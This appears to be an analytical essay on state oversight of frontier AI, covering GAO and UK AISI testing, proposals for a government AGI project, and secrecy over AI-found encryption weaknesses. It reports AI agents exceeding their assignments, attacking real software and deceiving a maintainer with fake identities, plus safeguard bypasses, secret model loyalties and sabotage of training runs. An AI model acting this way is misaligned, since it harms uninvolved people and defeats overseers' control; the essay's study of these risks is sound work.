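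Anthropic objected that the models hadn't all faced the same scenario, so readers can't compare them. It also objected that the GAO hadn't measured how far somebody could get without a chatbot, so the GAO couldn't say how much the chatbots had added. Both criticisms are right. Four successes in four tests are also a small sample, compatible with a true success rate as low as about 47% even if the four tests are treated as alike. But the GAO didn't need a comparison or a baseline to establish that a determined customer could get past the safeguards on four leading products.

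Anthropic could make these objections because the GAO had disclosed how it designed the test, which didn't require disclosing any prompts.

The GAO's method wouldn't work for every kind of oversight. Its staff used ordinary accounts, so they didn't need the companies' permission, but they could test only products already on sale, with the safeguards on. Testing a model before release still requires access from the developer. The GAO's report also came out about half a year after the tests, and all four companies said their products had improved since.

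### UK AISI and the security services

UK AISI, part of Britain's science and technology ministry, has such access. It shows that a civilian tester can use the security services' knowledge without belonging to them. Its main partner on cyberattacks is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending themselves and is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

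UK AISI has close ties to GCHQ and the NCSC. The encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute* describes Adam Beaumont, the interim director in early 2026, as GCHQ's former chief AI officer. UK AISI built its harder simulated networks in consultation with the NCSC, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In 2024 UK AISI said one reason to have state testers is that they can build national-security expertise into their evaluations.

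UK AISI nevertheless published detailed findings on the American models that CAISI no longer wrote about. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulated attack that it later used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average it reached step 22, compared with step 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial plant. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI said it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected network.

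On 28 September UK AISI published a less flattering test of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model attacked software outside its assignment, sometimes inventing people to deceive the software's developers. GPT-6 Astra carried such an attack through in 29.2% of its runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). UK AISI warned that the model might have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

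By December the institute could better answer the question it had left open in April. Its new network, Zero Energy, had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the new test's limits. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a wrongly configured router had given the models a better starting position than intended.

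The NCSC issued advice based on the result the same day. It told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix flaws within hours instead of days, and assume that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is out of date. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned them not to read the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A hospital's IT manager could therefore get both the civilian body's finding and the security agency's instructions without a clearance.

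UK AISI does not publish all its findings, and it publishes some only after a delay. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated in November, but it did not make this public until May. No title on its blog from January to late October 2026 announces the results of a chemical or biological test on a named frontier model, though several announce results on cyberattacks. The government also gets findings before the public does. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the Prime Minister had the Zero Energy findings before publication. The public got them about two weeks after OpenAI released the model they concerned, GPT-6.2 Astra.

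The institute's handling of its worst mistake is better evidence for the value of openness. On 28 July its security team noticed strange traffic leaving a test system. AI agents working on a hacking exercise had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. In its *Incident Report* (2026), UK AISI admitted that it had left internet access open for too long as models improved, had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, and had given the agents some faulty instructions. It also said it planned an outside review by METR.

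A secret tester might have fixed the same faults just as quickly, but other testers who left internet access open would not have learned from them. UK AISI was candid, but it could hardly have kept the whole affair quiet, because the agents had acted on GitHub, a public platform, in front of people who had nothing to do with the test. No statute requires the institute to publish, so a British government could stop its reports as easily as American officials stopped CAISI's.

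### Objections from both sides

People who want civilian testing doubt that the Federation's assessors would be independent. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres, and it already pays for much of their work and decides whether to renew their agreements. The Federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage because they can start work quickly. The centres don't depend on AI developers, but a sceptic would object that a centre that told the NSA its benchmark was poor would be criticising its own customer.

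Shared blind spots are probably a bigger danger than timidity. The centres recruit people who can get a clearance, train them on the government's view of the threats and give them many of the same problems to work on. In the example above, the centres might well belong in the lower half of the table. Adding a civilian or academic evaluator with a different background would help more, even one who could see only part of the material.

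The NSA could still ignore an honest assessor, because it would keep the final decision. Their disagreement would improve that decision only if the Director changed his mind or somebody else heard about it. Sending every disagreement to the intelligence committees and the inspector general would take little effort and wouldn't make anything public. Those bodies are poor at finding technical faults themselves, and each referral would give them a specific one to ask about.

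Supporters of classified testing object that every extra reader might leak the test or have it stolen by a spy. The risk adds up. If each reader has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, 20 extra readers add about a 2% chance of a leak that year, and 200 add about 18%. Government vetting would not remove the risk, since Snowden was a contractor with a clearance.

An outside checker seldom needs to see all the material. A dozen engineers could examine the tasks and logs, a committee could see the method and the disagreements, and the public could see the verdict. The damage from a leak also varies by field. The critical steps in building a nuclear weapon stay dangerous for decades, which is a good reason to let very few people see them. A hacking benchmark goes out of date much sooner. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2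 Astra did so on its first attempt. A leak would still do harm, but the NSA will have to replace its test questions often in any case. The June order covers only cyber capabilities, the field where the government can most safely add a few readers.

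## The case for a government AI project, and against it

The checks described so far depend on the developer and the government being separate organisations. Some people want the state to build the most advanced AI itself, or to take charge of the companies that do. Testing a model would then be part of managing a secret programme, and the testers and builders would answer to the same leadership. That leadership would also decide what to do about a bad result and whether to tell anyone.

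The proposals concern AI more capable than today's frontier models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Advocates of a government project expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research could speed up its own improvement.

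### What a government project could look like

| Form | Who builds the models | Who decides what to do with them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Researchers working for the government at a secure site | The government | Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project |
| Consortium | Company researchers, pooled under government security | The government, with the companies as partners | Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal of 2024 |
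| Gradual control | Separate companies | The companies, within limits that officials set through contracts, export rules or emergency powers | The export-control directive to Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Science programme | Companies build the general models, and national laboratories adapt them for research | The laboratories for their own research, the companies for everything else | The Energy Department's Genesis Mission |

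People often call all of these a "Manhattan Project for AI", which obscures their differences. A state laboratory or a consortium needs a founding decision and a great deal of public money, so Congress would probably have to vote on it. Gradual control needs neither, because officials can add conditions to contracts and export licences one at a time until they have a large say over what the companies release, without anyone having proposed a government project.

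The Genesis Mission, launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The Energy Department is connecting its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI models, and it has signed agreements with about two dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, which invites confusion, but it does not direct the department to build superintelligence or take over the companies' work. Although the programme gives the government cleared staff and secure computers that a later project could use, the leading companies still have most of the people who know how to train a frontier model.

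Several governments could also develop AGI together, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether they should. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the series as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue.

### What Aschenbrenner and the Commission proposed

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a consortium in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. On paper the companies might remain private, with a relationship to the Defense Department like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, but the result would be "functionally a project of the national security state".

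His three main reasons are that only the government could stop China from stealing the technology, that only a united effort could slow down when safety required it, and that a weapon this powerful should be under a democratic chain of command instead of a chief executive. His main claim, which he calls a forecast rather than a recommendation, is that the government will step in once officials understand what the companies are building, whatever anyone prefers.

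Advocates also cite the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. The first of the report's ten key recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the Commission voted for the report.

The Commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the Defense Secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for industrial supplies, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Because the money and equipment would go to private companies, the plan is closer to a large defence contract than to a state laboratory.

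The arguments about stolen models, pausing for safety and who should be in command are Aschenbrenner's, and the Commission's recommendation doesn't mention them. The Commission also leaves the goal unclear, because it defines AGI to include systems "as good as" people but then says they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A programme could meet the first standard years before the second, and Congress would need to know which one it was funding.

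### Would one project be harder to steal from?

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal them. The defence would need strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and physical protection for data centres, much of which only the government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly already penetrated every leading American AI company.

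If both are right, the government should help protect the weights, but it doesn't follow that it should merge the companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that officials could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them.

A simple calculation shows what merging would add. If *n* companies each have an independent chance *p* of losing their weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is

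1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With four companies and a 10% chance each, the total is about 34%. A merged project would be safer if its own chance were below that, so it could be three times as vulnerable as any one company and still reduce the risk. But if the government helped all four companies cut their chance to 2%, the total would fall to about 8%, and the merged project's chance would have to be lower than that to be worthwhile.

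These numbers are invented, and they make the merger look better than it should in two ways. One flaw in shared software or chips could expose all the companies, so their risks aren't independent, and the total risk for separate companies is lower than the formula gives. A thief who robs the merged project also gets everything, rather than the work of one of four companies, which may not be the best.

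Forethought also expects China to try harder and sooner to steal from a single project that held all of America's best work. It points out that some weak points, such as separate security systems, multiply with the number of organisations, while others, such as the number of employees, grow with total size. A large enough project could therefore have more weak points than several small ones.

If spies have already penetrated the companies, moving the same researchers and equipment into a government building would leave part of the problem in place. Vetting could remove some spies but also many researchers, because a large share of the top people in the field are Chinese nationals. The Manhattan Project had military security, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still gave the design of its plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Even *America's Superintelligence Project*, which is sympathetic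 to government involvement, warns that a national project wouldn't be easy to secure.

The risk of theft is a strong argument for government protection but a weak one for a single project. Forethought admits that it isn't expert in security and could be wrong about how many companies the government can protect. If the government could protect only one, Aschenbrenner's argument would be much stronger.

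### Could one project afford to slow down?

Aschenbrenner's safety argument starts from competition between AI companies. A company that finds a worrying sign in its newest model may want to stop training for a few months, but if its rivals carry on, it loses its position and the world gains little. For example, if the leading American company is two months ahead of the next one and twelve months ahead of China, it can pause alone for about two months before an American rival overtakes it. A merged project could pause for up to twelve months and still be ahead of China. Aschenbrenner calls such a pause spending "some of our lead".

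He rejects regulation as an alternative because he thinks it would be too slow for a period in which AI is rapidly improving itself. Officials would have to make decisions from ambiguous data within days, which he compares to fighting a war. In his example, a project's safety measurements have become hard to interpret, and its leaders are considering delaying the next training run by three months when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

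The example also shows the weakness in his argument. The leaders have only one American project to worry about, and they still feel unable to stop. Merging the companies ends the race at home, but the race with China continues and may speed up. Forethought lists several ways the twelve-month lead could shrink. China might merge its own companies in response, and might do it faster. It might blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, or the project could miss ideas because fewer groups were trying different approaches.

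The project's purpose matters too. If Congress had funded a programme "dedicated to racing", as the Commission proposed, its director would have to explain any halt to Congress. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their AI, and they contrast this with the first atomic test. When physicists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. By the time of that test, Germany had surrendered and the scientists were no longer in a race.

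A law could give separate companies some of a government project's ability to pause. Forethought suggests making developers get approval from a central body before they train a much more capable model, so that none gains by ignoring a delay. Aschenbrenner may be right that legislators would act too slowly, but they would also have to act to fund his project. The strongest point in his favour is that a single director can order a pause within hours, whereas a regulator facing four companies and their lawyers may need months. Whether the director would give that order depends on who the director is and what the President has asked for.

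### Who would notice if the project were misused?

Aschenbrenner's argument about command is his most persuasive at first sight. He argues that if superintelligence becomes the most powerful weapon in the world, a chief executive or a nonprofit board shouldn't control it. Companies' own safeguards are untested or have already failed. He writes that special governance structures at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. By contrast, elections, courts and the military chain of command have lasted for centuries, and the United States doesn't rely on private companies owning nuclear weapons to keep its government in check.

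Forethought objects that a single project would remove people and organisations able to notice and resist abuse. It worries especially about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to serve one person or faction while appearing to behave normally. Exposing a secret loyalty requires someone who understands such models, can examine the one in question, and is free to speak. At present, many such experts work for rival companies, which would gain from revealing a competitor's misconduct. In a single secret project, nearly all of them would work for the organisation they suspected, and classification rules would limit whom they could tell.

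Rivals are not very good at detecting hidden loyalties, though. They can question a competitor's public model, but they can't inspect its weights, and a well-hidden loyalty might never appear in ordinary use. The second half of Forethought's argument is stronger. When several companies have models of similar ability, capturing one of them doesn't give anyone a decisive advantage over everyone else. Businesses and the public also get better access because the companies compete to sell to them. A single project could keep its best model for its own leaders without losing customers to a competitor.

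Aschenbrenner can answer that the military could already seize power and doesn't, partly because generals would refuse an illegal order. But this check works only while leaders need people to carry out their orders. In a footnote, he warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without the company's employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. A president or general with the same system would likewise need fewer soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this danger at length and applies it to heads of state as well as company leaders. Long-standing government institutions are a better safeguard than a company's board, but superintelligence would weaken both.

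Both sides have suggested safeguards. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he would have the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. That would put their names on record, but senators who later learned of a problem in a secret briefing could be as limited in what they could say publicly as Wyden was about the phone records. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes government control as its scenario and proposes seven features to reduce the risks. Forethought would limit the project to the first stage of training and to safety testing, and have it share slightly weaker models with private companies, which could adapt and sell them. It doubts that any such rule would last, because a powerful enough project could ignore it. Competition constrains companies differently, since they lose business if they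 ignore their competitors.

Overall, Forethought tentatively judges that centralising is "probably net bad". One reason it gives is that it puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a better chance of an orderly pause. Much of the disagreement over a single project depends on which of these dangers seems larger, and evidence about today's models can't settle that.

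### Would a rival sit and watch?

Hendrycks and colleagues object to what they call the "monopoly strategy", in which one country races to superintelligence to dominate the rest. If the project succeeds, they argue, a rival will be at the mercy of whoever owns the result. If the project loses control of its AI, the rival may be destroyed along with everyone else. Either outcome threatens the rival's survival, so it has a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

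It would also have the means. They describe a ladder of increasingly open attacks:

- spying, to learn what to target
- covert sabotage, such as having a well-placed or coerced insider tamper with training data, or hacking the training run so that the finished model is disappointing
- open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants
- missile strikes on the data centre
- threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

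A large data centre is hard to defend because satellites can see it and no one can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no country can expect to complete a bid for an AI monopoly without interference. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

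How far up the ladder would a rival go? Let *p* be the chance that the project, if left alone, does the rival catastrophic harm, and *L* the size of that harm. Let *q* be the chance that an attack prevents it, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*

If *p* is 20% and *q* is 50%, the rival should attack whenever attacking would do it less than a tenth of the harm it fears. Quiet sabotage easily meets this condition. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed country might not, because the retaliation could be as bad as what the rival was trying to prevent. By this argument, hacking and tampering by insiders look likely, and bombing looks much less likely unless the rival is nearly certain of disaster.

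The same formula makes this hard to use as an objection to a *government* project in particular. If superintelligence threatens China's survival, it does so whether the President or a company builds it, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. A government project adds a declared national purpose, which makes the threat harder to misread, and perhaps a single large target. A state laboratory that promised to avoid a race for dominance would alarm a rival less than a private company openly trying to win one.

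They also attribute more to the Commission than its recommendation contains. They say its idea leads to a compound in the American desert and a stated goal of strategic monopoly, but the recommendation mentions neither. Its language about "racing to and acquiring" AGI would still be unlikely to reassure Beijing. The desert site is closer to Aschenbrenner, who ends his chapter with "See you in the desert, friends."

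Aschenbrenner expects sabotage too, and would defend the data centres against it. He also proposes offering other countries a deal modelled on the bargains that spread civilian nuclear power. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it to attack them, and in return those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects. But they would have to trust the United States to keep its promise, because it would soon be too strong for anyone to force it to.

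Secrecy makes the danger worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage keep the peace only if countries can see and reach each other's projects. Security would have to be tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but loose enough for a rival government to follow the project's progress. Training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but that could change. A rival that can't see how close a secret project is to finishing may assume the worst and attack early. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend openness about data centres. They still treat AI mainly as a matter for national security and rely on intelligence agencies to find dangerous projects abroad, so opposing a government project doesn't require supporting civilian oversight.

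### How close the United States was in 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which compares his forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026, finds that most of the technical forecasts it examined had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed to build superintelligence. The government had loosened its export controls. His forecast of a government project could still come true, and it is loose enough that heavy use of defence contracts might count as fulfilling it.

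Forethought disputes that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs are a common argument for inevitability, but they may leave fewer companies without leaving only one. If training a model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $300 billion, two companies can split the sales equally and each make a $50 billion profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly.

Altman, who runs OpenAI, was asked about nationalisation around the start of March 2026. He said it had long seemed to him that it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this didn't look very likely "on the current trajectory". Fortune, in reporting relayed by the discussion site SoylentNews, called the Defense Department's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic "a sort of soft nationalization". In the same session as Altman, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security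 partnerships, said the company's contracts wouldn't oblige it to hand over an AGI, because OpenAI controls which models it deploys. Three months later, export-control officials showed with Anthropic's models that a company's control over deployment has limits.

In 2026, calls for public ownership came mostly from the left, whose reasons differed from Aschenbrenner's. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, according to Faster, Please's *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, which described this as even less likely than Aschenbrenner's consortium. Owning half the shares would give the government votes and dividends, but wouldn't by itself make the companies' research secret.

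On 30 October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs shouldn't control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he wrote that he wanted the state to seize the companies, not rescue their investors, and objected that the industry was embedding itself in the "Security State". But a government that seized the companies might well hand their most dangerous models to the same security agencies.

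Opponents have been just as direct. Adam Thierer writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published six days after EO 14409, that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management or state ownership. Some of the most alarmed politicians want to stop the work instead of having the government take it over. In November Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI and urged the industry to change course. In response, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

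None of the official steps of 2026 created a state laboratory or a consortium. Companies still own the frontier models, pay for their training and decide what to build next. EO 14409 offers them voluntary tests, and the Super Intelligence Force's task is to coordinate policy rather than develop AI. The steps most closely resemble gradual control, and the export-control directive is the clearest example so far. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would extend that control by making the NSA's recommendations largely binding.

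Gradual control gives the government less than Aschenbrenner wanted. Officials can delay a release, but the companies still store and secure the weights themselves, and nobody has the authority to pause every developer at once. However, gradual control avoids the votes that a declared project would probably require. Congress would have to debate a trillion-dollar consortium, and the Senate might have to confirm its director, whereas the Commerce Department needed only a directive to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

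## Did secrecy reduce the danger from the encryption findings of 2026?

In December 2026 the public learned that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Encryption scrambles data, such as bank payments and medical records, so that only someone with the right key can read it. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so progress on one of those problems can weaken it in many places at once. The companies that made the discoveries had told the US government about them but had kept them from the public, reportedly for months.

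Keeping the methods secret probably reduced the danger, but concealing that the weaknesses existed is harder to defend, because the organisations that had to replace the old encryption didn't know they needed to hurry.

### The timeline, and who has confirmed it

The firmest evidence is a joint statement that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 5 December. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't calculate how long the weaknesses were kept secret.

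In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report, VandeHei (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI in private talks that summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei doesn't say who told him this.

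During the autumn, the government was already urging organisations to change their encryption, but it cited the threat from quantum computers rather than the AI findings. On 1 October the NSA (2026) announced measures to protect national security systems against that threat. On 4 November the NSA, CISA and an Australian agency published questions for organisations to ask their suppliers about the change. Nothing public shows whether the AI findings influenced either announcement.

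The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, citing people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research* adds that the agency wanted any further work "tightly restricted" to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about the request, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA probably did make the request, since two news organisations reported it, although they may have shared sources.

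The public heard about a different discovery first. On 16 November, Anthropic gave outside cryptographers drafts of its research on the mathematics behind the newer standards. Rumours began spreading on 25 November, and the next day the journal *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers describing an attack that the cryptographers judged far from practical. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that fears of a hidden discovery that would make modern cryptography useless had "proved unfounded".

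Two days later, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use, and described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. A joint statement issued the same day by the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters reported that the agencies had identified neither the discoveries nor the affected methods, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. Readers therefore had little to help them reconcile the two statements.

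That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged everyone to move to the newer standards. Cloudflare carries a large share of internet traffic. Its head, Matthew Prince, said he had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details yet, Arab News reports. The week's warnings also unsettled the markets for cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption. Faisal gives no figures, and some of the alarm came from the rumours.

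The Financial Times reported on 3 December that the companies' unpublished findings, not Anthropic's papers, had prompted the NSA's warning. Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's NCSC, confirmed to the newspaper that there was a new and valid discovery but said it posed no immediate threat. The companies then confirmed the newspaper's account in a joint statement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

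### What the government did with the time

Secrecy gave officials time to brief the organisations whose help they would need. Officials had briefed Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle, according to HeadTopics, and the NSA had briefed the NCSC. These companies supply much of the software and computing that others rely on, so briefing a few companies privately could protect many people. The preparation seems to have worked. Eight companies, several of them rivals, had an agreed text ready within hours of the government's announcement, and Google and Mozilla said the next day that they would move away from one widely used method.

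The guidance itself is less impressive as the result of months of preparation. It applies mainly to national security systems and their contractors. Sen reports in *NSA says AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* that it tells operators to find and remove many encryption methods but doesn't describe any of them as broken or weakened. None of these methods had been approved for those systems. New equipment for national security systems already had to use the newer standards from 1 January 2027, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Officials could have written most of this advice without any AI findings. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected, so the companies may have had less time to prepare than planned.

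The other benefit was that fewer people had the methods. A criminal group with little mathematical skill could have copied a published method, and the companies' restrictions prevented this. Restricting the methods didn't require hiding the problem from the public, though. On 2 December the government warned everyone without describing a method, and it could have issued a similar warning earlier.

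### Who needed to know

Keeping a flaw in an ordinary program secret for a few weeks does its users little harm, because they can't do much until the maker has written a patch. The encryption weaknesses are in the mathematics, so nobody can patch them, but the newer standards could already replace the affected encryption. Installing those standards in millions of systems is slow, and most of the people who have to do it didn't know about the findings.

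OpenAI and Anthropic's behaviour suggests how much difference the knowledge makes. They had planned to finish moving their systems to the newer standards several years from now, but have since brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. A bank that knew only what was public in September would have had no reason to cut its timetable so sharply.

The delay also does harm that nobody can undo later. The NSA says spies are already copying encrypted data in the hope of reading it when a method becomes available. Suppose a hospital's records need to stay private for 20 years and the hospital changes its encryption in 2030. An attack that becomes practical at any time before 2050 could expose records that spies copied in 2030. If the hospital had started and finished the change three months earlier, three more months of records would have been safe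 from this.

It is uncertain how many organisations would have acted on an earlier warning. They already had reasons to act, since an executive order had brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030, and AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* had warned by early September that AI might undermine encryption. Many organisations that ignored both would have ignored another general warning. But if the NSA had said that AI companies had already found something, it would have been much harder for a finance director to put off the work until next year's budget.

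The best reason for silence is that a warning also informs rivals. A foreign laboratory deciding whether to commit a lot of computing power to breaking encryption would want to know that others have made progress, and official confirmation is better evidence of that than rumour. Still, the government disclosed this information on 2 December, so silence could only delay the benefit to rivals. The delay was worthwhile if defenders used it to make themselves safer, but most of them couldn't.

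### The procedure for software flaws

The US government has had to make similar decisions for years. When an agency learns of a software flaw that the public doesn't know about, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The decision goes through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. The agency submits the flaw, the NSA's staff circulate it, and other departments, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury, say whether they want it disclosed. If they disagree, a board of their representatives decides. At least once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

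The charter tells officials to consider how many people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, whether it can be fixed, how valuable it is for intelligence, and how likely someone else is to find it. It says disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review.

Officials can also choose a middle option, such as telling people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. The warning of 2 December did roughly that. Nothing public shows that officials put the encryption findings through the procedure. It exists for flaws the government itself holds, and agreements with private companies can limit what the government may disclose. But according to HeadTopics' summary of the Times report, the NSA has also been running its own AI-driven tests of encryption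 standards for months and guarding the results closely. Any new weakness the agency found that way would be the kind the procedure is supposed to examine.

### How long a secret can last

The value of keeping a discovery secret depends heavily on how soon a rival makes it too. If the rival has a chance *p* of finding it in any month, and the months are independent, the chance that the secret survives *t* months is

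(1 − *p*)^*t*

If a rival has a 10% chance of discovering the secret each month, the probability that it remains undiscovered after six months is 0.9^6, or about 0.53. With three such rivals, the probability is 0.9^18, or about 0.15.

Two studies estimated how often someone else finds the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 secret hacking tools and the flaws they used. They estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of such flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied thousands of reported flaws in browsers and other common software, and found that other people rediscover 15% to 20% within a year.

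| Chance that somebody else finds it | Secret survives three months | Six months | A year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (Ablon and Bogart) | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 20% a year (Herr and colleagues, upper estimate) | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 10% a month (the invented example) | 73% | 53% | 28% |

By either published estimate, a few months of secrecy would be fairly safe. Older mathematical secrets sometimes lasted much longer. IBM researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers by 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics didn't publish it until about 1990. A British discovery from 1973 stayed secret for only four years before American academics made it independently.

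Those estimates and examples come from a time when people did the searching. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses within the same few months, and Google was reportedly making progress too. The joint statement doesn't say that the two companies found the *same* weaknesses, so this isn't clear evidence of rediscovery. But it suggests that developers with similar models will reach similar results at about the same time, and the companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The monthly chance of rediscovery should also rise as models improve. If it starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points each month, the chance that the secret lasts six months is only about 31%. The right figure for the encryption findings is unknown, but the bottom row of the table looks closer to it than the top row.

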